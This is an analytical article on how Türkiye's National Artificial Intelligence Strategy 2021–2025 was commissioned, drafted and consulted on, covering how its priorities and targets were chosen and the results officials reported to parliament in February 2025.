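# How Türkiye's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2021–2025 Was Drafted

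## The planning documents that commissioned the strategy

The National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2021–2025 (the Strategy) is Türkiye's first national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). Its Turkish title is *Ulusal Yapay Zekâ Stratejisi*, or UYZS; the English editions use the abbreviation NAIS. The government published it in August 2021. It has six priorities, 24 objectives under them and 119 measures to carry them out, along with targets for 2025 such as 50,000 people working in AI. The Digital Transformation Office of the Presidency and the Ministry of Industry and Technology wrote it together, a task assigned to them by Measure 473.1 of the government's yearly program for 2021. Measure 473.1 goes back to a five-year plan that parliament approved in July 2019.

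### The two authors

The Digital Transformation Office (Dijital Dönüşüm Ofisi, or DDO) came with the presidential system of government, which followed a 2017 referendum and formally began in 2018, according to *Yapay Zeka Bağlamında Dijital Dönüşüm Ofisi* (2020), an academic study of the office. Ali Taha Koç, writing as the office's head in *Kamunun Dijitalleşmesinde Millî Teknoloji Hamlesi*, explains that the government wanted a single body to coordinate its digital transformation. The office took on AI in 2019, when Presidential Decree No. 48 led to a Big Data and AI Applications Department within it. According to the DDO's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2021-2025* (2021), the full English edition of the Strategy, this was the country's first administrative unit specifically for AI. The department leads AI applications in priority public projects, coordinates a common data dictionary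 for public bodies and develops strategy on open data. Nearly all of these duties concern the state's own use of data, and the department can write AI strategies only for the public sector, under policies that the President sets.

The Ministry of Industry and Technology (the Ministry) holds the other AI mandate, which came a year later. In 2020 Presidential Decree No. 59 gave it the duty of making policy recommendations and strategies for critical areas such as big data, AI and cyber security, in order to raise the research and production abilities of individuals and businesses. The government set up a General Directorate of National Technology inside the Ministry for this work, with tasks that include expanding domestic production capacity and training researchers. By the end of 2020, two bodies had written authority to make AI strategy, one for the state and one for the economy. Neither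 mandate alone clearly covered a national strategy for ministries, companies, universities and the labour market. The division has lasted, at least in outline. TURKSAM's *Türkiye Unveils Its Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, on the action plan for 2026–2030, lists a directorate general for national technology and AI under the Ministry and another for public-sector AI under the Presidency.

### How a plan becomes a task

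Turkish planning starts with the development plan. According to the Ministry of National Education (MEB), Law No. 3067 of 1984 requires one every five years, and each plan takes effect when parliament approves it. There were twelve between 1963 and 2024. The State Planning Organisation prepared the first nine, the Ministry of Development the tenth, and the Presidency's Strategy and Budget office the eleventh and twelfth. The relevant plan here is the Grand National Assembly of Turkey's *The Eleventh Development Plan (2019-2023)* (2019), which parliament approved on 18 July 2019 as Decision No. 1225, a parliamentary decision rather than a statute. It lists numbered measures under numbered policies, and most of the measures have no responsible body or date.

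The Strategy and Budget office prepares the Annual Program, the President approves it by decision, and the Official Gazette publishes it. It has the force of an order within the executive. The program can follow the progress of a single document closely. For example, *2025 Yılı Programı* (2024), the program for 2025, reports that the DDO and the UN Development Programme produced a preliminary report for a national data strategy in February 2024 and that a draft technical specification is under way. It expects the finished strategy in the last quarter of 2025.

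Ministries also write strategies for their own fields, such as the Ministry's 2023 Industry and Technology Strategy. These strategies set out what the issuing ministry intends to do, but they bind other parts of government only if a further act gives them that effect.

Cumhurbaşkanlığı's *Ulusal Yapay Zekâ Stratejisi (2021-2025)* (2021), Circular 2021/18, was the further act that brought the Strategy into force. A presidential circular is a written instruction from the President to the public administration. Ministries and agencies have to follow it, but unlike a law, it cannot put new duties on citizens or companies. The chain of authority therefore begins with a vote in parliament and then runs entirely through the presidency.

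### From policy 473 to Measure 473.1

AI turns up in several parts of the Eleventh Development Plan, and two of them bear on the commission.

Policy 355, in the chapters on industry under the heading "Critical Technologies", provides for roadmaps for AI and twelve other technologies, including big data, robotics, quantum technology and biotechnology, as well as the infrastructure and trained people they need. The policies after it add new degree programs, better university laboratories and support for private research in the same technologies. AI is first on the list but gets no separate treatment.

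The other, Policy 473, is in the chapter on information and communication technologies and deals only with AI. It promises a national policy "for the advancement and use of AI-related technologies". Its only measure, 473.1, is a roadmap for national-scale work to develop "domestic technology production capabilities" in AI and to spread the efficient use of AI "across the whole economy".

The DDO and the Ministry cite measure 473.1 of the Annual Program for 2021 as their commission. This is probably the same item as measure 473.1 of the Eleventh Development Plan, since both the number and the subject match. A neighbouring entry, though only one example, also suggests that the planners keep the plan's numbers in the yearly programs and add the responsible institutions. Measure 470.1 of the plan is the establishment of an internet exchange point. TELKODER (2022), a telecommunications industry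 association, lists the same measure under the same number in the 2022 Annual Program, with the Ministry of Transport and Infrastructure first among the responsible bodies.

The name of the commissioned document changed during planning. The plan refers to a "national policy" in policy 473 and a "roadmap" in the measure under it. According to the Strategy, the 2021 program assigned the DDO and the Ministry to prepare a "National Artificial Intelligence Strategy" to establish a long-term roadmap for AI. The change mattered in practice because a roadmap for a technology and a strategy for a country are different tasks. The Strategy's chapters on regulation, ethics and the labour market go well beyond the two aims in the plan's measure. Its account of the assignment includes no deadline, so it can't be used to judge whether August 2021 was late.

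The task may have been older than the 2021 program. In the English edition, the first sentence of the executive summary ties the Strategy to the plan and to the Annual Program for 2021. The same sentence in the Turkish original, Cumhurbaşkanlığı Dijital Dönüşüm Ofisi's *Ulusal Yapay Zekâ Stratejisi 2021-2025* (2021), has "Annual Programs" in the plural and no year. The Strategy's figures on AI funding for private companies from TÜBİTAK, the state research council, also stop in March 2020, which would fit with analysts being at work that year. Both details suggest that some version of the task was in the 2020 program, but neither is strong evidence. The plural could be a loose phrase, and March 2020 could have been the latest month with usable figures.

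The plan's policy 355 seems to have led to a separate document. In August 2021, the same month as the Strategy, the president's council for science and technology policy issued a technology roadmap for AI, Cumhurbaşkanlığı Bilim, Teknoloji ve Yenilik Politikaları Kurulu's *Yapay Zekâ Teknoloji Yol Haritası* (2021). The council had earlier compared 27 technology areas and ranked "AI and machine learning" and "big data and data analytics" highest for impact and feasibility. According to the Strategy, the roadmap covers strategic targets, the products and technologies critical for reaching them, research projects to develop those products and technologies, and the sectors that would use them first. This is close to what policy 355 promises, though in this case no shared number proves the connection. The Strategy also describes the roadmap as still in preparation, so this part of its text was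 presumably finished before August.

Some of the plan's content also appears in the Strategy. Under critical technologies, the plan includes an analysis of needed skills (measure 356.1), interdisciplinary undergraduate and graduate programs (356.2) and research support for innovative entrepreneurs (358.1). In the Strategy, the DDO and the Ministry promise professional definitions and competencies for AI, new undergraduate and graduate programs, and better public incentives. One of the expert commissions that reported for the plan wanted the law changed so that entrepreneurs could use government data to build products. The Strategy includes an Open Government Data Portal and faster release of anonymised datasets. These overlaps are weak evidence that the Strategy was derived from the plan, because almost any AI strategy of those years would have included university programs and open data,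 and the drafters were also reading foreign strategies. The measure number is stronger evidence than all these overlaps together.

### The 2023 Industry and Technology Strategy

In 2019, the Ministry published its own strategy for the years to 2023. In the introduction to the Strategy, the DDO and the Ministry say that both the 2023 strategy and the Eleventh Development Plan made AI one of the country's critical technology areas. Policy 355 confirms this for the plan, but the passages they quote from the 2023 strategy, where the word is "disruptive" rather than "critical", do not quite support it.

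The first of these three passages concerns research incentives, which the Ministry wanted to extend to work in factories, university laboratories, offices and workshops, with software and AI development environments in mind. In the second, the Ministry planned to work with international companies to enter fields such as AI, machine learning and robotics quickly, since building them up from nothing would take time. The Turkish original adds that the Ministry would also consider buying companies or technology where necessary and would create support for doing so. The English edition omits this clause, so foreign readers get a milder version of the policy. The third passage, which does not mention AI by name, sets a target for Türkiye to bring out at least 23 smart products that led the world in market share or brand value, in one or more disruptive fields.

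The clearest example of what carried over into the Strategy is the Türkiye Open Source Platform, which the drafters expressly attribute to the 2023 strategy. The platform was meant to train 500,000 software developers, and its early work included two software schools and open-source projects on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. The Eleventh Development Plan lists it as measure 472.1, directly before the policy on AI, so three documents name the platform. The Strategy also promises activities to develop the open-source ecosystem.

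Other ideas return in altered form. The 2023 strategy aimed at centres of excellence in research, and the Strategy has clusters and centres of excellence for advanced AI research. The Ministry had also wanted to bring technology suppliers together with the manufacturers who needed their products. Similarly, in the Strategy's Sectoral Co-Creation Laboratories, which are shared facilities in TÜBİTAK's AI institute, institutions bring a problem and data and meet experts and industry representatives who can help. The Strategy does not trace the laboratories to the 2023 strategy, and the same ministry may simply have had similar ideas twice. The 23 smart products did not return, and none of the Strategy's seven headline targets for 2025 is about products or market share.

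The drafters list four further strategies as relevant background, describing them as related to AI "directly or indirectly". The passages quoted from the national strategies on cyber security and intelligent transport mention AI, but those from the 2023 Education Vision and the Smart Cities Strategy do not. The Education Vision passage is about raising moral and curious individuals and creating digital teaching content, and the Smart Cities passage is about liveable cities and better urban services. The drafters assert that these two documents are related to AI but don't show how.

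### "Digital Turkey" and the "National Technology Initiative"

Two political programmes recur throughout the Strategy, starting with President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's foreword. The fullest explanation of them in English is in the Presidential Digital Transformation Office's shorter edition of the *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2021-2025* (2021).

"Digital Turkey" (Dijital Türkiye) is the government's vision of a country that competes globally by using digital technology to raise productivity and by drawing value from data. The drafters date the strong political emphasis on it to the 2018 change of system, which also produced the DDO. The vision mainly concerns digital government, although its definition also covers social and economic life.

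The "National Technology Initiative" (Millî Teknoloji Hamlesi) concerns the domestic production of critical technologies. The drafters describe it as a response to turmoil and structural change in the world economy, which had made such production a priority for both welfare and national security. They present it as "an objection to monopolization" in science and technology. English readers can easily miss how often it comes up because the translators used different names for it. It is the "National Technology Act" in the Eleventh Development Plan and the "National Technology Move" in the full edition of the Strategy.

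The commission has a textual link to the National Technology Initiative, because policy 355 of the plan presents the roadmaps for AI and the other critical technologies as a means of achieving it. Policy 473 and its measure mention neither programme. However, the drafters define the common goal of the two programmes as using AI in all areas of social and economic life and raising the domestic share in its development, which matches the two aims of measure 473.1, production and use. The DDO and the Ministry seem to have taken these two aims from the plan and linked each to a political programme. The executive summary also states that the priorities, objectives and measures are all in harmony with both programmes, but it gives no argument for this, and a reader could hardly test it.

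The programmes cannot be neatly assigned one to each author. Koç, as head of the DDO, wrote an article on the National Technology Initiative in the digitalisation of government, treating it as an inclusive effort that extends to public services. The initiative has also lasted longer as a label for industrial policy. A foreword to the Ministry's next strategy, *2030 Sanayi ve Teknoloji Stratejisi*, still uses it to frame goals of technological independence. The foreword to *Türkiye Yapay Zekâ Eylem Planı* (2026), the AI action plan for 2026–2030, has a related phrase about blending technological sovereignty with the country's civilisational values. Erdoğan's 2021 foreword expresses nearly the same idea, a technological breakthrough "combined with our deep-rooted civilization experience".

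### The sequence, 2019 to 2021

The circular came about two years and one month after the vote on the plan. When the strategy was commissioned within that period depends on the date of the Annual Program for 2021. These programs appear before the year they cover (the one for 2025 came out in October 2024), so the assignment probably dates from late 2020. If so, the DDO and the Ministry had less than a year between the formal order and publication, which makes it more plausible that they started the groundwork earlier. The President signed the circular, which also created the Steering Committee that oversees the Strategy, on a Thursday, and the public launch followed the next Tuesday. SETA's *Turkey's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, an explainer from an Ankara think tank, gives that Tuesday as the document's release date too.

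| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July 2019 | Parliament approves the Eleventh Development Plan, with policy 473 and measure 473.1 on AI |
| 2019 | Decree No. 48 leads to the DDO's AI department; the Ministry publishes its 2023 Industry and Technology Strategy |
| March 2020 | Last month in the Strategy's data on TÜBİTAK funding for companies |
| 2020 | Decree No. 59 gives the Ministry its AI mandate; TÜBİTAK's AI institute opens |
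| Probably late 2020 | The Annual Program for 2021 assigns the Strategy to the DDO and the Ministry under Measure 473.1 |
| August 2021 | The president's science and technology council issues its separate AI technology roadmap |
| 19 August 2021 | The President signs Circular 2021/18 |
| 20 August 2021 | The circular appears in Official Gazette No. 31574 and the Strategy takes effect |
| 24 August 2021 | The government launches the Strategy in Gebze, an industrial district near Istanbul |

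## Who was consulted and how

The DDO and the Ministry describe their consultation in about a page of the Strategy, listing seven activities. Three were desk research on existing national plans, the work of public bodies and examples of AI in companies. The other four involved outsiders: talks with organisations and experts, workshops, exchanges with foreign specialists and a survey of firms. The Strategy calls this a "participatory approach". In his foreword, Erdoğan goes further and says that "all the relevant stakeholders" contributed.

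### Talks, workshops and a survey

The drafters held the talks partly in person and partly online. The English edition from the Presidential Digital Transformation Office calls them "interviews", which suggests set questions and a record of the answers. The verb in the office's Turkish original, *görüşülmüş*, means only that the drafters met or spoke with people. The drafters don't describe what they asked or how long a typical meeting lasted.

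The DDO and the Ministry also ran two workshops to assess the current situation and institutions' needs. Participants listed the country's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats in AI. *Ulusal Yapay Zekâ Stratejisi ile Ülkemiz Yeni Bir Atılım Başlatmıştır* (Aydın and Müftüoğlu, 2021), an article by two DDO staff members, places the workshops in Ankara and Gebze and says that all stakeholders took part. Neither the article nor the drafters' account gives dates. The drafters' account also omits the four lists, so readers can't use it to check whether a weakness raised at the workshops became a measure in the strategy.

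Besides holding their own workshops, the drafters took an active part in ten national workshops and studies on AI, which they don't name. They also exchanged ideas with international organisations and with experts from four countries that already had an AI strategy. The drafters counted more than 60 countries with a published strategy but don't say which four the experts came from.

The last method was the "Artificial Intelligence Activity Survey" (*Yapay Zekâ Faaliyet Anketi*), which went to companies in technology development zones (Türkiye's science parks) and to companies with research and development centres. Its purpose was to learn about the firms' AI work, which makes it closer to a stocktaking than a consultation, since a firm can describe its projects without being asked what it wants from the government. The choice of firms was also narrow. A textile manufacturer with no research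 centre, for example, would not have received the survey, although one of the six priorities is to transform ordinary companies and their workforces.

Where they describe the survey, the drafters give no sample size, response rate or results. Some findings may appear in the Strategy without being attributed to the survey. Aydın and Müftüoğlu report about 200 AI start-ups in Türkiye, roughly half of them in technology parks and 73% in Istanbul. These figures could have come from the survey, but Aydın and Müftüoğlu don't say so. The survey evidently did not establish how many people worked in AI. In their chapter on the current situation, the drafters write that they could not obtain sound data on this because the official classifications of occupations were inadequate.

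### What the figures count

The drafters put a number in brackets after each group they consulted. The table combines the numbers for the three kinds of public body so that readers can compare the talks with the workshops.

| Group | Talks | Share | Workshops | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | 36 | 35% | 40 | 37% |
| Private sector | 38 | 37% | 38 | 35% |
| Universities | 26 | 25% | 26 | 24% |
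| Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) | 3 | 3% | 4 | 4% |
| Total | 103 | | 108 | |

The 36 public bodies in the talks were the Presidency and its affiliates (7), ministries (16) and the ministries' affiliates (13). The list of talks also has an entry for "domain experts in different disciplines (103)". The other six figures in the list also add up to 103.

The drafters probably spoke with one expert at each of 103 organisations and counted the same meetings twice, first by organisation and then by person. Two unrelated groups of this size would be unlikely to match exactly. This is only an inference from the totals, however, and the 103 experts may be a separate group, which would bring the talks to 206. The Turkish wording allows that reading because it lists the experts last, as one more item, without a word such as "total". The executive summary also supports it by mentioning the experts'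 evaluations separately from the talks and the workshops. If the experts were a separate group, the share of NGOs in the talks falls to about 1.5%.

Except for the experts, the figures are probably counts of organisations. The workshop list refers to "public institutions" and "private sector organizations", and the government had 16 ministries from 2018 until April 2021, when the President split one of them in two. The drafters would plausibly have consulted every ministry. The wording for universities is looser (the workshop list has "academia"), so the 26 could in principle be individual professors.

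The two columns are also very similar. The private sector has 38 in both and universities have 26 in both, while public bodies and NGOs are slightly higher in the workshops, as one would expect if the drafters mostly met the same organisations twice. All the figures in the account add up to 314 participants, but the number of different organisations could be as low as 108.

That is a respectable number for a first strategy, and the balance between government, business and universities is fairly even. NGOs were poorly represented, with only three or four places for professional associations, consumer and rights groups and possibly trade unions, which the drafters do not count separately. Yet the drafters expected that automation could eliminate jobs across "large segments of society".

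### What the Turkish Informatics Association asked for

The best evidence of what people outside government wanted comes from the Turkish Informatics Association (Türkiye Bilişim Derneği), an NGO for the computing field. It held a one-day workshop in Ankara on 12 October 2019 to prepare its own AI strategy document. According to the association's report, *Yapay Zekâ Stratejisi Çalıştayı Sonuç Raporu* (2019), participants sat at six tables, two each for officials, companies and academics. They wrote down their own ideas, then merged them in stages until each group had a single list. In the afternoon the organisers mixed the tables, and the participants picked priorities and attached goals and actions to them.

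The organisers published all three lists, which differed between the groups. Academics complained that institutions did not share data and that standards were missing. Companies cited costs, the loss of skilled people to other countries and a reluctance to share data even inside one organisation. Officials wanted more awareness, incentives for the private sector and better coordination by the state. The organisers then counted how often the proposed goals referred to each problem. The most frequent were education policy and creating an international research ecosystem in Türkiye.

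The organisers also printed the participants' names and employers. The list has 37 people, although the text gives 36 and the association later gave 45. Two of them worked for the DDO. Another, Zümrüt Müftüoğlu, came from the national standards institute and had joined the DDO by the time she co-wrote the article on the Strategy. The office therefore had direct access to the association's views almost two years before the Strategy was published. The workshop may be one of the ten national events on the drafters' list, but nothing confirms this.

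After about a year of further discussion, Adalı, Afyonluoğlu and colleagues (2020) wrote the association's full report on AI, dated September 2020. They mention drawing on the AI strategy that the DDO was then preparing. This suggests that the DDO started before its formal assignment, which probably came late that year, and it is better evidence than the hints in the Strategy itself.

Adalı and colleagues wrote in their report that Türkiye had no AI strategy with contributions from all stakeholders and social consensus behind it, and that small groups were doing the existing work in isolation, with much repetition. They predicted that even a finished strategy would be of limited use without the stakeholders' agreement. They also argued that an approach produced under a "public monopoly" would not win public awareness or a sense of ownership. In their model, professional chambers and NGOs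 are a fourth pillar beside the state, companies and universities, responsible for guarding social values and overseeing the others' work. They ended their summary by offering to help with the national strategy if given the task, so they evidently had no formal role in it at that point.

Many of the association's requests have a counterpart in the Strategy's executive summary, where the drafters set out its main commitments.

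| Request in 2019 or 2020 | Closest commitment in the executive summary |
|---|---|
| A data dictionary and open, anonymised public data | National Data Dictionary, Open Government Data Portal, anonymised datasets |
| New definitions of AI occupations, new degree programs | Both |
| Shared high-performance computing | Better services from existing and new infrastructure |
| Support for open-source software | Activities to develop the open-source ecosystem |
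| Ethics boards in the relevant institutions | Activities on ethical and legal aspects, trial of a "Trustworthy AI Seal" |
| A duty on public bodies to publish data | Production and sharing of data, no duty |
| 0.5% of gross national product for a five-year AI budget | Better incentives, no spending figure |
| Disclosure of which firms and projects receive public support | None |

The association largely got its way when it asked the government to build or offer something. The executive summary softens or omits the association's requests for the government to bind itself by publishing data, committing money or disclosing who receives support.

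The matches in the upper half of the table are weaker evidence of influence than they look. The data dictionary and open data had been among the DDO's legal duties since 2019, and Adalı and colleagues noted that work on the dictionary was nearly finished. The DDO would have included both without any workshop. University programs and skills were already in the Eleventh Development Plan. An unusual request that appeared in the Strategy would be stronger evidence, but the clearest examples of such requests, such as the spending share, were left out.

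The drafters did read the 2020 report. They cite it alongside work by the OECD and the World Economic Forum when explaining how they chose the priorities, and it is the only study by a Turkish NGO that they discuss there. They list only the headings of its seven problem areas, including "stakeholder roles" and "strategies", and do not mention that under "strategies" the association had criticised the government's way of drafting them.

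A national data strategy was one of the association's most urgent requests. Adalı and colleagues called for one in September 2020, but it was still unfinished more than four years later, when the Annual Program for 2025 came out.

### How far the claim of participation holds

Others outside government were more positive about the Strategy. *Veri Bağımlı Yapay Zekâlar Çağındayız* (Acar, 2021) is an interview with Zafer Küçükşabanoğlu, founder and head of the AI Policies Association (AIPA), published in the September 2021 issue of the state broadcaster's journal, which also carried Aydın and Müftüoğlu's article. Küçükşabanoğlu called the Strategy revolutionary for Türkiye and compared it to promotion from the second division to the first. He praised the drafters for covering ethics, law and the effect on occupations as well as technology, and thanked the Ministry and the DDO.

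His praise is evidence of how people received the Strategy but has little bearing on how the drafters wrote it. He recalls attending the launch in Gebze and mentions no earlier contact, though Acar didn't ask him about the consultation. AIPA also seems to have been very new, since he describes most of its programme in the future tense. It may have been founded too late to take part.

In May 2021, AIPA and a research company surveyed the public's perceptions of AI. Respondents most often named doctors as the occupation AI would hurt most (22%), followed by teachers and academics (15.7%). The drafters did not list asking the public among their own methods, which all went through organisations, experts and firms. This fits poorly with the values they set out in the Strategy, where they call for "effective public participation" to help people from every part of society make informed decisions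 about how AI should be used.

The claim of a participatory process is therefore partly right. The drafters sought out a good number of organisations across three sectors, and at least one critical report from outside reached them. But the published account is better evidence of consultation than of participation. It contains no participants' names or submissions, and doesn't mention a draft that outsiders could comment on. Such records may exist in the files of the DDO or the Ministry, or in a separate publication. Without them, we can tell roughly how many organisations the drafters met, but not whether any of them changed the text. The Informatics Association, a voluntary body, published the attendance list, forms and separate views of each group from its one-day workshop of some 40 participants, so it would not have been difficult to do the same for the two government workshops.

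### The consultation for the 2026–2030 action plan

The government consulted differently five years later. In the foreword to *Türkiye Yapay Zekâ Eylem Planı*, Mehmet Fatih Kacır, the Minister of Industry and Technology, reports workshops with nearly 500 professionals from public bodies, companies, universities and NGOs. A Citizen Opinion Survey also produced more than 2,200 proposals for action. Kacır adds that the planners drew on a report by parliament's research commission on AI. Neither parliament nor individual citizens appear among the groups consulted for the Strategy.

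The figures of about 100 and about 500 are in different units, so they don't show that the consultation grew fivefold. The later figure is a count of people, while the earlier ones are mostly counts of organisations, which may have sent several people each. The 2,200 is a count of proposals, so the number of citizens who answered could be higher or lower. Kacır calls them "qualified" proposals, which suggests that someone had already filtered out others.

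Opening the consultation to citizens was still an improvement, and it addressed the most obvious gap in the first one. In other respects, the newer account is less detailed. Kacır doesn't break down the 500 by sector, so the share of NGOs can't be calculated for 2026 as it can for 2021. The plan has 16 actions, about one for every 140 proposals from the public, and he doesn't identify any that began as a citizen's idea.

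## How the priorities and targets were chosen

In the full English edition of the Strategy, the Presidential Digital Transformation Office says the drafters chose the priorities by comparing documents. They considered Türkiye's own plans and sector strategies, the advice of international organisations, other countries' AI strategies and the criteria behind international AI rankings. The Office does not mention the talks, workshops or survey in this explanation, though the workshops may still have influenced the measures.

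### From the sources to six priorities

The drafters reduce each foreign source to a few headings. The six from the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI, which Türkiye has joined, are research and development, the digital ecosystem, the regulatory framework, AI experts, the labour market and international cooperation. The five from the strategies of EU countries are experts, the move from laboratory to market, networks for spreading the technology, regulation and infrastructure. The five from the World Economic Forum's advice to governments are capacity, investment, adoption, expansion and regulation.

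They treat three rankings and data reports in the same way. The Government AI Readiness Index, by the British consultancy Oxford Insights and a Canadian research centre, covers public administration, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. Stanford University's AI Index covers research and development, the economy and inclusion. The Global AI Index, by the British news company Tortoise Media, covers investment, innovation and implementation.

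From all this the drafters derive six "areas of influence" on which AI policies concentrate:

- training experts and adapting the education system
- research, entrepreneurship, data and infrastructure
- an ethical and legal framework
- international cooperation
- the effect of AI on jobs and professions
- the transformation of institutions and companies

The Strategy also has six priorities, but the drafters split the area on research and data into two priorities and merged the last two areas into one. They don't explain either change.

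| Priority | Objectives | Measures | One of its targets for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training AI experts and increasing employment | 4 | 25 | 5,000 academics working in AI |
| 2. Supporting research, entrepreneurship and innovation | 4 | 22 | 1,000 AI start-ups |
| 3. Facilitating access to quality data and technical infrastructure | 4 | 14 | 1,000 open datasets |
| 4. Regulating to accelerate socioeconomic adaptation | 4 | 17 | 20 start-ups testing products under special rules |
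| 5. Strengthening international cooperation | 3 | 11 | Participation in 100 cross-border project calls |
| 6. Accelerating structural and labour transformation | 5 | 30 | 250 municipalities using AI in city services |

Each of the OECD's six headings corresponds to one priority, so they fit the final list better than the drafters' own areas of influence do. Of the foreign lists the drafters quote, only the OECD's has headings for the labour market and international cooperation. The drafters could have derived most of the structure from the OECD recommendation alone, and the other sources mainly confirm it.

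The comparison is good evidence that the Strategy followed international practice, but weaker evidence that these were the right priorities for Türkiye, because a drafter in almost any country could have read the same documents and reached the same six. The Strategy says that national policy was taken into account, but it doesn't show which national document supports which priority or mention any rejected candidates. It also postpones a choice that would have been specific to Türkiye, since one measure under Priority 6 is to decide later which sectors should come first in applying AI.

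### Priority 1, from source to target

Priority 1 shows how the levels of the Strategy connect. It comes from the heading "AI domain experts", which the drafters found in both the OECD recommendation and the EU countries' strategies. They reason that AI depends on several other technical fields, such as robotics and data science, so both developing and applying it require people with advanced skills. In their review of the situation in Türkiye, they conclude that the country first needs to define AI occupations and take an inventory of its experts and researchers.

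Objective 1.1 is to increase the employment of AI experts in line with each sector's needs, and it has seven measures. The first is to measure the current workforce and project future needs, and the second is to write skill maps, occupational definitions and national standards. The others include improving conditions for remote work, employing skilled foreigners and offering incentives for internships. The related target is 50,000 people working in AI by 2025.

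The reasoning is clear until the last step, the target of 50,000. That figure doesn't follow from the objective or its measures. The study that could have justified it was one of those measures, so the drafters set the target before anyone had estimated the need.

Their own background figures suggest that 50,000 was very ambitious. About 480,000 people in Türkiye worked in information and communication technology occupations, so more than one in ten of these jobs would have had to be in AI, unless the new jobs were in other occupations. The drafters also cite an estimate that AI employment worldwide was approaching 250,000 in 2019, so Türkiye alone would have needed a fifth of that number. The worldwide estimate may use a narrow definition of an AI job, but the drafters don't define one for their target. Their annex distinguishes AI experts, researchers and practitioners but doesn't specify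 which of them count.

### An "exploratory" strategy

The drafters called the Strategy "exploratory" because it was the country's first in this field, AI was developing quickly, and other countries kept revising their own strategies. They were sure that AI would transform the economy and society, but not how or how fast. They wanted the government to act carefully enough to avoid major mistakes and quickly enough to use the opportunities AI offered. They therefore expected to review needs and adjust the steps during the five years. They described the Strategy's common points and the guides that would follow as "living and constantly evolving references".

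This is also why the 119 measures contain little detail. They outline actions, and the implementing institutions would work out the details in later action plans. For example, one measure provides for incentives to hire research assistants and lecturers in AI, but gives no amount, date or responsible institution.

Leaving the details open was reasonable for a first strategy in a fast-moving field. The numerical targets fit this approach less well, because the drafters considered the future too uncertain for detailed actions but still predicted the number of AI academics, start-ups and open datasets four years ahead. They wrote about adjusting the steps during implementation, but not the targets.

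### The targets and their baselines

Five of the seven headline targets for 2025 are numerical. The other two are to give locally developed AI applications priority in public procurement and to contribute to international rules on trustworthy AI and cross-border data. The drafters list another 33 targets under the priorities, and four of these repeat headline targets. The GDP and international rankings targets are not among those four, so neither is tied directly to a priority.

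| Headline target for 2025 | Baseline in the full edition | Closest related figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI contributes 5% of GDP | None | Forecasts for the world economy |
| 50,000 people working in AI | None | About 480,000 in ICT-related occupations |
| 1,000 of them in central and local government | None | About 10,000 public IT staff |
| 10,000 holders of graduate degrees in AI | None | 14 master's programs and one doctoral program in AI |
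| A top-20 place in international AI indices | 67th of 172 (Oxford Insights), 41st of 54 (Tortoise) | |

Only the rankings have a baseline, and the drafters don't explain how they arrived at any of the five numbers. Even for the rankings, they don't say which indices count or whether Türkiye has to be in the top 20 in all of them. The shorter English edition from the Presidential Digital Transformation Office has no chapter on the current situation, where the full edition gives the baseline ranks, so it presents the targets without any baseline.

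The GDP target is the hardest to interpret. The strategy promises to raise AI's contribution "to 5%", which implies a lower starting figure, but gives none. It also doesn't define the contribution. This could mean the output of companies that make AI products, or it could include productivity gains in every factory and bank that uses them, a far larger and less certain amount. The strategy cites forecasts that AI will add $13–15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, but doesn't connect them to the 5%.

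The target for graduate degrees is worded inconsistently. In the full English edition, the number of degree holders is to rise "to" 10,000 in the executive summary but "by" 10,000 in the chapter on Priority 1. The Turkish wording quoted by Sarıgül (2025), an opposition member of parliament, supports "to". Without knowing the starting number, we can't tell how much the difference matters.

The drafters used the rankings both to choose the priorities and to set a target. This makes a better rank weaker evidence of progress, because a government can improve its score by doing what the compilers count. Oxford Insights gave Türkiye zero for "vision" in 2020, probably because the country had no national AI strategy. If so, publishing one would have raised that score.

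The drafters may also have misread the other ranking. They write that Türkiye did better in infrastructure, commercial entities and development than in Tortoise's four other categories. These three have the highest numbers in the drafters' chart (48, 43 and 42). But the numbers are probably ranks among the 54 countries, which would make these Türkiye's three worst categories.

### Results by February 2025

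The most detailed results come from a hearing on 4 February 2025, when DDO officials appeared before parliament's research commission on AI (minutes in TBMM, *Tutanak Dergisi*, 2025). The Strategy then had almost eleven months left.

| | Baseline | Target for 2025 | Reported in February 2025 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI start-ups | 205 | 1,000 | 1,004 | All |
| Academics working in AI | 1,218 | 5,000 | 1,326 | 3% |
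| Oxford Insights ranking | 67th of 172 (2020) | Top 20 | 53rd of 188 (2024) | 30% |
| Tortoise ranking | 41st of 54 (2019) | Top 20 | 34th of 83 (2024) | 33% |

The start-up target was the clear success, if the baseline and the later count are comparable. The baseline came from a commercial database, while the officials gave no source or definition for the later count. Many companies had good reason to call themselves AI companies after 2022, so part of the increase may come from companies relabelling themselves.

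The number of academics rose by only 108, when the target required an increase of almost 3,800. The officials reported 25 undergraduate programs in AI, up from four in the Strategy, and 357 graduate programs. The graduate figure probably uses a broader definition than the Strategy's, which found only 15 in AI and 29 in related fields such as robotics and big data. The 1,326 academics work out to between three and four for each of the 382 programs. Yunus Emre, a member of the commission, asked whether the government was sending people abroad to train as teaching staff. The officials replied that the scholarship programs gave priority to AI, but they had no numbers with them.

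Türkiye rose about a third of the way to 20th place in both rankings, gaining 14 places in the first and 7 in the second. The number of places gained is a safer measure than the change as a percentage of the countries ranked, which makes the improvement look larger because the compilers were adding countries.

The minutes also allow a rough check of some smaller targets. The officials reported 3,301 theses on AI against a target of at least 1,000, but did not say over what period. The Public Data Space, a shared platform for analysing government data, was meant to include at least 50 institutions but was still in a pilot phase. Another target was at least 40 projects in the Public AI Ecosystem, the DDO's framework for AI in government. The first funding call under that name had produced five projects. Sixteen public institutions had applied to the second, and work on its technical requirements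 was still under way. Other projects may also count towards the 40.

The officials had no result for two of the most prominent targets. Utku Çakırözer, another member, asked how close the country was to the target of 50,000 jobs. Furkan Civelek, who headed digital transformation coordination at the DDO, answered that no reliable figure was possible because the occupational definitions did not yet exist. Private companies had their own counts, but these differed widely because each company used its own definition. He hoped that a standard would be ready in a year or two and that the number could then be taken from social security records. Creating these definitions was the second measure under Objective 1.1.

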